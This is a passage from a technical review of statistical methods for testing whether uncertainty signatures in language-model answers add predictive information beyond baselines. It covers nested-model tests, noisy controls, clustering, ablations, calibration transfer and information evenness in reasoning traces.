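Many researchers prefer to report a gain in AUROC, and some test that gain for significance. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, argue against testing it when the models are nested. They simulated studies of 500 patients with an established marker and a new one, and ran each setting 2,000 times. When the new marker added nothing, the likelihood-ratio test was significant in 4.3% to 5.9% of runs, close to the intended 5%. The DeLong test, the most common test for comparing two AUROCs, was significant in at most 0.6%. It was so conservative that it also missed real improvements. In one setting where the new marker helped, the likelihood-ratio test detected the improvement in 90.5% of runs and the DeLong test in 35.9%.

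Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, object that these simulations misuse the DeLong test and so don't show that AUROC itself is a poor basis for testing. Vickers and colleagues largely concede the point about the test. They note that DeLong and colleagues designed it to compare two separate diagnostic measures, and that it probably fails here because the models are fitted and tested on the same patients. Cook cites a proof that when a new marker adds nothing to a nested model, the difference in AUROC isn't normally distributed, which makes the standard p-value invalid. Both sides can therefore agree that a non-significant DeLong test on nested models is weak evidence against a signature.

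The two kinds of test can also disagree on real data. Vickers and colleagues describe a study in which body mass index significantly predicted high-grade prostate cancer beyond the established markers (p = 0.001). Adding it to the model raised AUROC only from 0.718 to 0.725, and the test of that difference gave p = 0.6. The association is probably real, but the gain is small. A single test of whether a new predictor adds anything, with an estimate of how much, describes this result better than two conflicting tests.

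### Curved relationships

Shah and Peters note that a partial correlation of 0 is equivalent to adding no information when all the variables jointly follow a normal distribution. A right-or-wrong label is never normally distributed, so a feature can add information despite a partial correlation of 0, or add none despite a nonzero one.

Suppose short, medium and long answers are equally common, and 90% of the short answers are right, compared with 60% of the medium and long ones. A signature records whether the model changed its approach at least once, which happens in every medium and long answer and in no short one. Length completely determines the signature, so the signature adds no information beyond length. But a straight line fitted to the three lengths predicts accuracies of 85%, 70% and 55%, which are too low for short and long answers and too high for medium ones. A straight line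 that predicts the signature from length is wrong in the opposite direction at each length. The errors of the two lines therefore correlate, and the partial correlation is 0.16 in absolute value, enough to be significant with 300 answers.

Logistic regression has the same problem if it includes length only as a linear term. In this example, the signature then appears to add 0.017 nats. Replacing lengths with their ranks, as Althoubi did, doesn't help here, because three equally common and equally spaced lengths have equally spaced ranks.

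One remedy is to test the signature within strata, groups of answers with similar baseline values, like the length groups that Braun and colleagues used. In the example, every answer in a stratum has the same signature value, so the false increment disappears. The Mantel–Haenszel test combines evidence across strata, and Vickers and colleagues regard it as testing the same basic hypothesis as the likelihood-ratio test. Stratifying becomes impractical with several baselines. Ten groups for each of three baselines make 1,000 strata, an average of one answer per stratum in a study of 1,000 answers.

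A spline works better with several baselines. It is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined at chosen points, so the predicted log-odds can bend as length increases. The researcher gives each baseline a spline in both the smaller and the larger model, so that curvature in the baselines is not credited to the signature. The signature can have a spline too, but this adds more weights to the test, which raises the p-value for a given statistic. A statistic of 10 gives a p of 0.002 with one added weight and 0.04 with four.

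Shah and Peters propose a more general version of partial correlation, which allows any regression method. One regression predicts the signature from the baselines, and another predicts the chance that the answer is right. For each answer, the researcher multiplies the two prediction errors to get a product R. The test statistic is

T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where n is the number of answers. If the signature adds nothing and the regressions are accurate enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

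The regressions don't have to be very accurate, because the bias in T depends on the product of their errors. Roughly, the product of their mean squared errors must be much smaller than 1/n. With 1,000 answers, if each regression has a mean squared error of 0.01, the product is 0.0001, a tenth of 1/n. According to *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure* (2021), an advantage of such tests is that researchers only have to choose a suitable regression method, which is often easier than making assumptions about the whole distribution of the data.

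Dividing by the standard deviation of R also corrects a fault in the usual significance test for partial correlation. Shah and Peters give an example in which the signature and the outcome both vary more when the baseline is far from zero, but are unrelated at any given value of the baseline. The products of their errors have a variance of 3, while the usual test assumes a variance of 1. In large samples, a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% would have a rate of about 26%. Something similar could happen if a signature varies most among long answers and correctness is also hardest to predict for those answers.

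T, too, can miss information that the signature adds. If a high value of the signature predicts correctness for short answers and, equally strongly, errors for long ones, the products can average to zero. The larger regression model can detect this pattern if it includes the product of length and the signature.

### Order of entry

A regression that adds predictors one at a time attributes any variance they share to the one entered first, as in the study by Watkins and Glutting. For example, the signature has a correlation of 0.40 with correctness.

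| Order | Credited to length | Credited to the signature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length first | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.266 |
| Signature first | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.266 |

The signature explains 16% of the variance if it enters the regression first and 1.6% if it enters after length. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures what the signature adds to the baseline. Choosing and stating the order in advance, with the signature last, avoids this ambiguity. The order of the baselines then doesn't affect the signature's increment.

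Hunsley and Meyer advise against stepwise regression, in which a program orders the variables by how well they predict in the sample. The program picks up chance patterns, so the order often changes in a new sample. It may also enter the signature before the baselines, in which case the regression doesn't test whether the signature improves prediction beyond them. Hunsley and Meyer accept stepwise selection among the baselines if the signature is entered afterwards.

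They also describe Lindenberger and Pötter's measure of how much of the variance a predictor explains is shared with other predictors. In the table, the signature explains 0.160 of the variance alone and 0.016 beyond length, so it shares 0.144, or 90% of what it explains alone, with length.

### Several answers to the same question

The likelihood-ratio test assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same question share its difficulty, its wording and any systematic error the model makes on it. If the 1,000 answers in the earlier example are eight answers to each of 125 questions, the p-value of 0.002 is too small.

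The size of the error depends on how similar the answers to a question are. For m answers per question, the variance of the signature's estimated weight is larger than the usual formula implies by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × c(S) × c(E),

where c(S) is the correlation between the signature's values for two answers to the same question, and c(E) is the correlation between their prediction errors. Suppose c(E) is 0.5. A signature with the same value for all eight answers, as semantic entropy has, gives a factor of 1 + 7 × 1 × 0.5 = 4.5. The statistic drops from 10 to about 2.2, and p rises to 0.14. A signature that varies a lot between answers to the same question, with a c(S) of 0.2, gives a factor of 1.7, a statistic of 5.9 and a p of 0.015.

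The preprint *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, treats this as a common failing. Citing Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), it reports that standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times as large as the ones papers usually report. Tripling the standard error multiplies the variance by nine, so 1,000 answers would provide about as much evidence as 111 independent ones.

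Resampling by question corrects the problem without a formula. The researcher draws 125 questions at random from the original 125, with repeats allowed, and takes all eight answers to each question drawn. They refit the larger model on this sample, record the signature's weight, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded weights gives a 95% confidence interval. Resampling individual answers instead would break up the groups and repeat the original mistake.

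The interval should be for the signature's weight rather than for the gain in log-likelihood on the fitted data. That gain can't be negative in nested models, so its interval would lie above zero even if the signature were useless.

### Controls that contain noise

The remedies so far assume that the researcher can measure the baseline accurately, which is true of length but not of question difficulty. Psychologists describe the accuracy of a measure by its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the quantity it is meant to measure. A measure with a reliability of 0.6 has a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with that quantity.

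Take the case with a partial correlation of 0 again, but let the control be how easy the question is instead of how short the answer is. True easiness has a correlation of 0.50 with correctness and 0.60 with the signature, and it fully explains the signature's correlation of 0.30 with correctness. The researcher has only an estimate with a reliability of 0.6. Random noise lowers both of the control's correlations by a factor of 0.77, to 0.39 and 0.46. Their product is now 0.18 instead of 0.30, so

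partial correlation = (0.30 − 0.18) / √(0.85 × 0.784) = 0.15.

With 300 answers, p is about 0.01. The researcher would conclude that the signature helps predict correctness beyond difficulty, although the true increment is 0. More accurate estimates of difficulty shrink the false increment, but even a good estimate doesn't eliminate it.

| Reliability of the control | Partial correlation (true value 0) | Answers at which it becomes significant |
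|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | About 8,600 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | About 610 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | About 180 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | About 90 |

Using more answers makes the mistake more likely, because it reduces random error but not the bias. Westfall and Yarkoni ran their ice-cream simulation 10,000 times, controlling for heat ratings with a reliability of 0.4, and sales significantly predicted pool deaths in 92% of runs. They also calculated false-positive rates for studies of different sizes, assuming that the control fully explains the relationship and is as reliable as the new predictor. The rate should be 5% in each case.

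| Sample size | True correlation of the control with the predictor and with the outcome | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Reporting the size of the increment doesn't remove the bias. In another of their examples, the true partial correlation is 0.01, but the average estimate with 100 observations is 0.22 when the reliabilities are 0.4 and the predictors overlap strongly.

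In a large sample, two noisy measures of the same quantity will usually each remain significant when controlling for the other. So finding this pattern for a signature and semantic entropy doesn't show that they measure different things, though researchers commonly argue that it does. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that if two such measures both have a reliability of 0.8 and the quantity has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, then more than 65% of the time a researcher with 300 observations would wrongly conclude that they measure different things.

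The researcher may instead find that the signature is significant and semantic entropy is not, and conclude that the signature is better. This reasoning is faulty even with perfect measures, because one predictor's p-value can be just below 5% and the other's just above it. The right check is to test whether their partial correlations differ.

### Correcting for noise

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, which treats the control's true value as an unobserved variable and the available measure as a reflection of it with a specified amount of noise. With a single control, a simple calculation has much the same effect. Dividing the observed correlations of 0.39 and 0.46 by √0.6 restores the true values of 0.50 and 0.60, and the partial correlation returns to 0.

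The correction requires a value for the reliability. If it is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest trying a range of values and reporting how the conclusion changes. In the example, assuming a reliability of 1 gives a partial correlation of 0.15, 0.8 gives 0.10, and 0.6 gives 0. They applied this approach to whether honesty-humility, a personality trait, predicts drug use beyond five standard traits. It did so only if the reliabilities were at least 0.78, but estimates from the data averaged 0.74, so the evidence was weak.

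Language-model researchers can often estimate reliability directly, because they can run the model again. If questions' success rates over four attempts correlate at 0.73 with their success rates over another four, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the rate over all eight attempts as 2 × 0.73/(1 + 0.73) = 0.84. By the same formula, a single attempt has a reliability of about 0.4, and a reliability of 0.95 would take about 29 attempts per question. These figures are approximate, since a success rate is noisier for a question the model gets right half the time than for one it nearly always gets right.

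Reruns can't correct every estimate of difficulty. If the control is other models' error rate, the reliability figure from reruns doesn't account for differences in what is hard for those models and for the model under study.

Correcting for noise also makes real increments harder to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated how many observations a structural equation model needs to detect a real increment 80% of the time when the control and the new predictor overlap strongly.

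| True partial correlation | Control measured perfectly | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | Probably tens of thousands |

The new predictor was given no noise, so real studies would need more observations. Most signatures that add anything to a good baseline set probably add little, so they belong in the bottom row. For these, improving the estimate of difficulty may take less work than collecting enough questions to make up for a poor one. When the overlap was weak, a measure with a reliability of 0.8 needed no more observations than a perfect one.

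### Does controlling for length remove too much?

A defender of a signature can raise the opposite objection, that controlling for length would remove part of what the signature is supposed to measure. A model that is unsure may check its work, try other approaches and so write more, in which case length would partly reflect uncertainty. Devic and colleagues explain the length effect by saying that longer traces contain more points at which the model was uncertain, which gives this objection some support.

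The answer depends on whether the claim is about prediction or cause. Two causal explanations fit the case with correlations of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. In one, length affects the signature and correctness separately, for example because longer answers contain more hedging words and more steps that can go wrong. In the other, the signature measures uncertainty, which makes the answer longer, and the extra length leads to errors, perhaps because the answer reaches the output limit. In both, the correlation between the signature and correctness is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, and the partial correlation controlling for length is 0.

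Which story is true doesn't matter for prediction, because anyone who has the answer also has its length, and a signature that adds nothing to length can't improve their forecasts. It does matter for explaining why the model fails. In the second story, uncertainty is the root cause of the errors, and a partial correlation of 0 isn't evidence against that. A researcher can therefore accept that a signature adds no information beyond length and still argue that it measures uncertainty. That argument needs other evidence, such as experiments that change length without changing the model's confidence, as Braun and colleagues tried to do by inserting counting into reasoning traces.

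The same distinction applies to noisy controls. In the example with a reliability of 0.6, the signature improves predictions for someone who has only the rough estimate, raising the explained variance from 0.150 to 0.168. Hunsley and Meyer make a similar point about psychological tests. If a new test predicts better only because it is more reliable, the improvement helps someone who wants accurate predictions, but it doesn't show that the test measures anything new.

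The objection is right about one practice, which is removing the part of a signature that length explains and testing how well the remainder alone predicts correctness. This discards whatever length itself predicts. A nested regression avoids the problem by keeping length in the model.

A large partial correlation also does not show that a signature reflects a cause of errors, because the signature may be a suppressor. Suppose answers are long either because the question is hard or because the model is wordy, and wordiness has no effect on correctness. Among answers of the same length, the wordier ones tend to be answers to easier questions, so they are right more often. With the correlations used earlier to illustrate suppression (0, 0.5 and 0.6), the partial correlation of wordiness with correctness is 0.43 in absolute value, even though changing the model's wordiness would not change its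 accuracy.

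## Ablation, transfer to new data and effect on decisions

The tests in the previous section fit and evaluate a model on the same answers. In an ablation, the researcher fits one predictor with the signature and one without it, then compares the two on questions that were not used to fit either one.

### Running an ablation

The researcher first splits the data into training and test sets by question, so that all answers to a question are in the same set. If a question had answers in both sets, a flexible predictor could identify it, for example by its unusual length, and base its prediction on how often the model got it right in the training set. A signature might then seem useful only because it helps to identify the question.

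The researcher then fits a baseline predictor and an extended predictor on the training questions, tuning both equally. Tuning means choosing settings, such as the number of pieces in a spline or the penalty on large weights, by trying them on part of the training set. If the researcher tries fifty settings for the extended predictor and one for the baseline, some of the gain may come from the extra tuning rather than the new features.

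Both predictors then estimate the probability that each test answer is correct. Log loss depends on how accurate these probabilities are, while AUROC depends only on their order, so a signature can improve one and worsen the other. The gain on test answers can be negative, unlike the gain on training answers. A useless signature slightly improves the fit to the training answers and worsens the average loss on new answers by about as much.

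To get a confidence interval, the researcher resamples the test questions, keeping each question's answers together, and recalculates the gain each time. Suppose the loss falls from 0.560 to 0.552, an estimated gain of 0.008, and the middle 95% of resampled gains runs from −0.002 to 0.018. Because this interval includes negative values, the new features could make predictions slightly worse. The interval applies to one pair of fitted predictors. Repeating the whole procedure with other splits shows how much the gain depends on the training questions.

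As a final control, the researcher shuffles the signature's values among the answers and reruns everything, including the tuning. If the real signature gains 0.008 and a hundred shuffled copies gain between −0.003 and 0.002, simply adding an input doesn't explain the result. If the signature has one value per question, the researcher has to shuffle the values between whole questions, so that answers to the same question still share a value.

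An ordinary shuffle also breaks the signature's relationship with the baselines, so it can't expose a false increment that comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Shuffling the signature only among answers with similar baseline values can expose it. In the earlier example, a signature recorded whether the model changed its approach, which it did in every medium and long answer and in no short one. Shuffling that signature among answers of the same length changes nothing, so the shuffled copy produces the same gain as the original, which shows that the gain is false.

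### Adding a signature and removing one

Suppose a paper proposes two signatures, A and B, which contain the same information.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Baseline set | 0.78 |
| Baseline set and A | 0.80 |
| Baseline set and B | 0.80 |
| Baseline set, A and B | 0.80 |

Adding either signature to the baseline set raises the score by 0.02. Removing either one from the full predictor doesn't lower the score, because the other makes up for it, but removing both lowers it by 0.02. Reporting only single removals would therefore make it look as if neither signature matters.

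The opposite happens when two features predict correctness only in combination. In the earlier table of short and long answers to one-step and multi-step questions, each feature alone has an AUROC of 0.5 and the two together have 0.80. Adding either one to a predictor with no features therefore doesn't raise the AUROC, but removing either from the full predictor lowers it by 0.30.

Testing whether a signature adds information to the baseline set requires adding it to that set. Removing it from the full predictor instead tests whether it is still needed alongside the paper's other new features. When a paper proposes several signatures, both results are useful, as is the effect of removing groups of similar signatures together.

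Fitted weights are just as easy to misread. In Althoubi's six-input predictor, the weights for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on were −0.015 for length and 1.018 for agreement, although length alone had an AUROC of 0.868 on the same benchmark. Length probably had such a small weight because agreement and the other inputs already provided most of the same information.

### Why the usual AUROC test fails for nested models

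The DeLong test divides the difference between two AUROCs by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. The test is unreliable when researchers fit and test nested models on the same data. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) warned against this use in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*.

The fault isn't that AUROC measures something unrelated to added information. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, proved that, for ideal forecasts, AUROC stays the same only if the new predictor adds nothing. Let p(B) be the true chance that an answer is right given the baselines, and p(B, S) the chance given the baselines and the signature. An ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every threshold. No ranking based on B and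 S has a higher curve at any point than the ranking by p(B, S). If the areas under the curves for p(B) and p(B, S) are equal, the curves must therefore coincide, which means that the two forecasts have the same distribution and the same variance. But

variance of p(B, S) − variance of p(B) = average of (p(B, S) − p(B))²,

so equal variances make the two forecasts identical. Testing the signature's weight and then testing the gain in AUROC is therefore testing one hypothesis twice.

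A rough calculation shows why the DeLong test so rarely detects a gain. When the signature has a small weight w, its effect on AUROC in the sample is about

gain = g × w − ½ × h × w²,

where g is the slope at zero and h measures how quickly the curve bends down. For a useless signature, g differs from zero only by chance. Logistic regression chooses a weight close to the best one for the sample, w = g/h, so the gain is g²/(2h). The DeLong test treats this weight as if it had been fixed in advance, which gives a standard error of about (g/h) × SE(g). Dividing the gain by it leaves

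½ × g / SE(g),

half of what a proper test of the slope would give. To reach the usual threshold of 1.96, the slope has to be 3.92 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about once in 11,000 samples instead of once in 20.

The simulations by Pepe and colleagues agree well with this. With a useless predictor, the DeLong test was significant in at most 0.2% of samples. With a useful predictor and 1,000 patients, the test of the weight detected it in 90.8% of samples and the DeLong test in 28.0%. Halving the statistic from the test of the weight would give a detection rate of about 26%. Resampling the patients and refitting both models each time raised detection only to 66.6%. Michael's preprint, *Inference on the Difference of AUCs Based on Fitted Values*, derives the correct distribution under general conditions. It is a combination of products of normal variables.

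An ablation avoids this problem because its weights are fitted on other questions. Chen and colleagues simulated the DeLong test with two fixed models and independent test data and found a false-positive rate between 4.4% and 5.4%. In this setting, however, the test compares the two predictors as fitted, not the best predictors that unlimited training data would produce. A signature that adds information can therefore fail the test because the training set was too small to estimate its weight well.

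The likelihood-ratio test also gives more false positives in small samples. When Chen and colleagues added a useless sixteenth predictor to fifteen others, the test was significant in 10.3% of samples of 90 patients and in 5.5% of samples of 960. A researcher with many baseline predictors and only the 90 AIME problems could easily report that a useless feature improves prediction.

Pepe and colleagues also recommend a single test, of the new predictor's weight, followed by an estimate of the gain in performance. In data on 284 patients with suspected narrowing of a kidney artery, a blood measurement was added to the established predictors. Its weight differed from zero (p < 0.001), and AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.82, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.01 to 0.08. If researchers do test the gain, Pepe and colleagues suggest testing whether it exceeds the smallest gain that matters, rather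 than zero. For a signature, that smallest gain depends on the resources needed to compute it.

### Transfer to other benchmarks

Held-out questions from one benchmark resemble the training questions, but a user's questions may not. Althoubi fitted the six-input predictor, which also uses answer-token entropy, a hedge count and a probe score, only on MATH-500. The table shows how much its AUROC exceeded that of agreement alone.

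| Model | Gain, all five benchmarks | Gain, without MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | +0.028 | +0.028 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.000 | −0.017 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | +0.015 | +0.014 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | +0.021 | +0.030 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | +0.014 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | −0.001 | −0.014 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.020 | −0.002 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.004 | −0.039 |
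| Mean | +0.0118 | −0.0003 |

Althoubi concludes that the combination adds nothing that generalises and that its advantage on MATH-500 is "fit, not signal". That is right on average across the eight models, but without MATH-500 the four reasoning models gained a mean of about 0.014 and the other four lost about as much. The reasoning models' gain may be real, but four models from two families are weak evidence for it.

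The combined predictor probably lost its gain because the best weights differ between benchmarks. Gemma-3-27B's predictor had the largest weights on length and on the probe, and it also lost the most. For this model, the AUROCs of both signals were more than 0.2 lower on other benchmarks than on MATH-500. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because a predictor with six weights can fit little of the noise in 500 problems. Testing on a held-out part of MATH-500 could separate the two explanations, because overfitting would reduce the gain there too.

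The comparison adds five inputs to agreement at once, unlike an ablation of a single signature, so inputs whose weights transfer badly could hide the benefit of a useful one. For example, the answer-token log-probability had a higher AUROC on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500 for six of the eight models, while agreement had a lower AUROC on them for seven.

Transfer to another model family can also worsen calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy. To calculate the expected calibration error, evaluators group answers by predicted probability, find the gap in each group between the average prediction and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Each cell below gives the calibration error, followed by the AUROC, on the four benchmarks other than MATH-500.

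| Family that supplied the weights | Applied to Gemma-3 | Applied to Olmo-3 | Applied to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.148 / 0.819 | 0.343 / 0.837 | 0.142 / 0.728 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.264 / 0.813 | 0.097 / 0.870 | 0.152 / 0.843 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189 / 0.806 | 0.097 / 0.864 | 0.099 / 0.843 |

On Olmo-3, weights from Gemma-3 ranked answers nearly as well as Olmo-3's own weights, but their calibration error was 0.343 instead of 0.097. Answers with a predicted 50% chance of being correct might actually be correct 16% or 84% of the time, so a threshold chosen on Gemma-3 would be unreliable. Weights from Qwen3 were as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as its own. Calibration can therefore carry over between model families, but it doesn't always.

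Researchers can recalibrate the predictor with labelled answers from the new model by fitting a curve that maps its old probabilities to the observed accuracy. If the curve is strictly increasing, the ranking of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. Pepe and colleagues advise recalibrating a model before judging its performance in a new population.

### The ceiling on multiple-choice questions

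Two of the four other benchmarks are multiple choice, where lucky guesses limit the AUROC of any signal. Althoubi's formula for this limit, given earlier, follows from assuming that a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the model's accuracy is a, then K/a of its right answers come from knowledge and the rest from lucky guesses.

An ideal signal places every known answer above every wrong one, and so wins all of those pairs. It can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, because the model did the same thing in both cases, so it wins only half of the pairs that involve a lucky guess. The maximum AUROC is therefore

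K/a + ½ × (1 − K/a) = ½ + K/(2a).

For Gemma-3-12B, agreement scored far lower on GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU-Pro, but the most a new signature could add is about the same on both. On GPQA-Diamond, K is 0.181 and a is 0.386, which gives the earlier ceiling of 0.5 + 0.181/0.772 = 0.735. Agreement scored 0.605, so a new signature could add at most 0.130. On MMLU-Pro, agreement scored 0.867 and the ceiling is 0.980, so it could add at most 0.112.

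In all sixteen combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark, agreement scored at least 0.094 below the ceiling. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would only lower the ceiling. That holds if the model is at least as likely as a random guess to be right on every question. A model with a misconception breaks this condition because it repeatedly chooses a particular wrong option.

Suppose Gemma-3-12B had misconceptions about 30% of the questions and always got them wrong. To reach the same accuracy, it would have to answer 28% reliably correctly and guess on the other 42%. A signal that ranked the reliably correct answers first, guesses second and misconceptions last would have an AUROC of 0.93. So 0.735 is a ceiling only for signals that can't detect misconceptions. Since models repeat some errors in every sample, a signature's score above 0.735 wouldn't necessarily be a mistake.

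### From better predictions to better decisions

An increment has practical value only if it changes what someone does. Pepe and colleagues describe one measure of this, net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced for medical decisions. For a system that accepts or rejects answers, it becomes

net benefit = share accepted and right − t/(1 − t) × share accepted and wrong,

where t is the lowest chance of being right at which accepting an answer is worthwhile. A threshold of 75% means that one accepted error cancels out three accepted right answers.

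In the earlier agreement example, a system that uses agreement alone with a threshold of 75% accepts every high-agreement answer, for a net benefit of 0.40 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.10. With the signature, it accepts only the group that is 95% right, which doubles the net benefit to 0.2375 − 3 × 0.0125 = 0.20. With a threshold of 60%, the signature changes no decision, so the net benefit is 0.25 with or without it.

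Majority voting is a different decision because it chooses among several answers to one question. Althoubi tested whether giving more confident answers more weight would improve it, using seven weightings, one from each of the six signals and one from the combined predictor. Across eight models and five benchmarks, this made 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote over eight samples. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the fourteen that would be expected by chance.

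Weighting the votes seldom changes which answer wins. If five of eight answers are 12 and three are 15, then 15 wins only if its answers have an average weight more than 5/3 that of the others. Across all the comparisons, the weighted and plain votes picked the same answer in 64,566 of 65,576 cases, or 98.5%. Using agreement as the weight can't change the winner, because agreement is either the same for every sample or highest for the most common answer.

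The absence of significant results in 280 comparisons is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two votes differed on an average of only 3.6 problems per comparison. To pass the strictest step of the correction, a method would need at least 13 such differences, all in its favour, so most of the comparisons had little chance of reaching significance. Althoubi acknowledges that the tests are conservative for this reason. Where the votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the remaining cases, weighting raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points overall. The data are consistent with a benefit of that size, which would rarely matter.

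There was also little left to gain on some benchmarks. Plain voting with Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode was already right on 96.4% of the MATH-500 problems, and no vote can help when all eight samples are wrong. Raw accuracy gains can also mislead comparisons between models that start with different error rates. On MATH-500, voting reduced single-answer errors by 24.9% for the models without reasoning and 25.0% for those with it, although the raw gains were 3.5 and 1.1 percentage points. Althoubi withdrew an earlier claim based on the raw gains.

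These results cover only weighted voting with eight samples. Discarding the least confident answers before voting can change the winner more easily. In the example with five answers of 12 and three of 15, keeping only the four most confident answers makes 15 win if all three answers of 15 are among them, even if the differences in confidence are small. Results might also differ with more samples.

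They also do not show that a signature is useless for deciding which questions to pass to a person or another model, which depends on ranking questions. But this use can also fail. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which a system used confidence to route each question to one of three models. The system scored 0.36, while always using the middle model scored 0.40.

### Equal token cost and equal coverage

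When a signature needs extra computation, the baseline should get the same amount. Suppose a signature requires three additional answers and raises the AUROC of two-sample agreement on mathematics from 0.706 to 0.74. Those three answers could instead have been used for five-sample agreement, which averaged 0.761 in the tests by Del and colleagues. The signature therefore improves on the two-sample baseline but uses the extra tokens less effectively than five-sample agreement does.

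Comparisons should count tokens as well as samples when answers differ in length. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B used about 9,600 tokens to answer a MATH-500 problem eight times, and the majority answer was right on 89.4% of the problems. With reasoning on, a single answer took about 5,250 tokens and was right 94.8% of the time. A signature that improved the vote among the eight shorter answers by two percentage points would still be less accurate than turning reasoning on, and would use more tokens. Token counts should also come from the model under study. In Althoubi's comparison, reasoning models used 6.6 times as many tokens as the others, but Qwen3 used only 4.5 times as many with reasoning on as with it off. The rest of the difference came from how verbose the model families are.

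Coverage needs to match for similar reasons. Suppose a system answers 60% of the questions with the baseline predictor and gets 88% of them right, but answers 45% with the extended predictor and gets 92% right. The extended predictor may be no better, because the system might also reach 92% with the baseline if it answered only the 45% of questions that the baseline scores highest. At equal coverage, any gain comes from answers that only one predictor accepts. If each predictor accepts 500 of 1,000 answers and both accept the same 480, the accuracy of the accepted answers can differ by at most 20/500, or four percentage points.

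Some signatures can't be calculated for every answer. For instance, a measure of how uncertainty changes during reasoning needs a trace of some minimum length. If answers without the signature are dropped only from the extended predictor's results, the extended predictor and the baseline are tested on different questions. A fair comparison either tests both on the same answers or uses the baseline's prediction where the signature is missing.

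The grader can create the same mismatch by failing to read some answers. Before comparing Qwen3's two modes, Althoubi set a limit of two percentage points on the difference between their rates of readable answers, and all ten comparisons met it. Which answers are counted also affects the guessing ceiling. The ceiling of 0.735 for Gemma-3-12B covers only answers that gave a valid option. Counting the others as wrong lowers the model's accuracy from 38.6% to 35.9% and would lower the calculated ceiling to 0.702.

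## Evidence on smoothness and rhythm in reasoning traces

A mean log-probability does not depend on the order of the values it averages. Two reasoning traces can have the same mean even if the model's uncertainty falls steadily in one and jumps around in the other. A measure of smoothness could therefore add information to the mean. Several groups have proposed such a measure, and most start from a theory of human speech.

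### The uniform information density hypothesis

According to this hypothesis, people spread information as evenly as they can over what they say. The information in a word is its surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words).

A word has a high surprisal if the preceding words made it unlikely. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, take a listener's total effort to be proportional to

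Σ surprisalᵏ + c × N,

where N is the number of words, c is a positive constant and k is greater than 1. Suppose k is 2. Four words with a surprisal of 2 each contribute 4 × 2² = 16 to the sum, while four words with surprisals of 5, 1, 1 and 1 contribute 28, although both sets add up to 8. If k were 1, the two would take equal effort. The case for evenness therefore depends on effort growing faster than surprisal.

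A reasoning trace has no listener, so it is unclear whether evenness matters there. Gwak and colleagues tested this in two preprints with the same title, the longer one just named and a shorter one by Gwak, Son and Kim (2025).

### Global and local evenness

Both papers split a trace into steps at blank lines and use the average next-token entropy of each step as its information density. The longer paper rescales the densities within each trace to range from 0 to 1, then measures their evenness in two ways.

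A trace has high global evenness when the variance of its rescaled densities is low. It has high local evenness when it has few spikes and falls between neighbouring steps. A spike or fall is a change more than two or three standard deviations from the trace's average change. The main results use three standard deviations.

A trace can be locally even but globally uneven. For example, densities of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 fall smoothly and have a variance of 0.125. Reordered as 0.5, 1, 0, 0.75, 0.25, they jump up and down but have the same variance. Variance ignores order, so only the local measure captures smoothness.

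The rescaling also makes the two measures overlap. Suppose ten steps alternate between entropies of 0.1 and 0.3. After rescaling, they alternate between 0 and 1, and their variance is 0.25, the highest possible. If an eleventh step had an entropy of 2.1, the other ten would alternate between 0 and 0.1, and the variance would drop to 0.077. A single large spike can therefore make a trace look more even globally, so choosing traces with a high variance partly amounts to choosing traces with few spikes.

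### Choosing among traces for the same question

The short paper reports that correct traces are globally uneven, and the longer paper also finds that globally uneven traces are usually correct more often. The longer paper's abstract appears to contradict this because it reports gains from selecting more uniform traces, but those gains come from local evenness.

In the longer paper, each model answered every question five times, and a selection rule picked one of the five traces. The table shows the accuracy of the selected traces, averaged over three random seeds. AIME, BRUMO and HMMT are mathematics competitions with 30 questions each, and MinervaMath has 272 university-level questions. R1-Distill-7B is short for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model.

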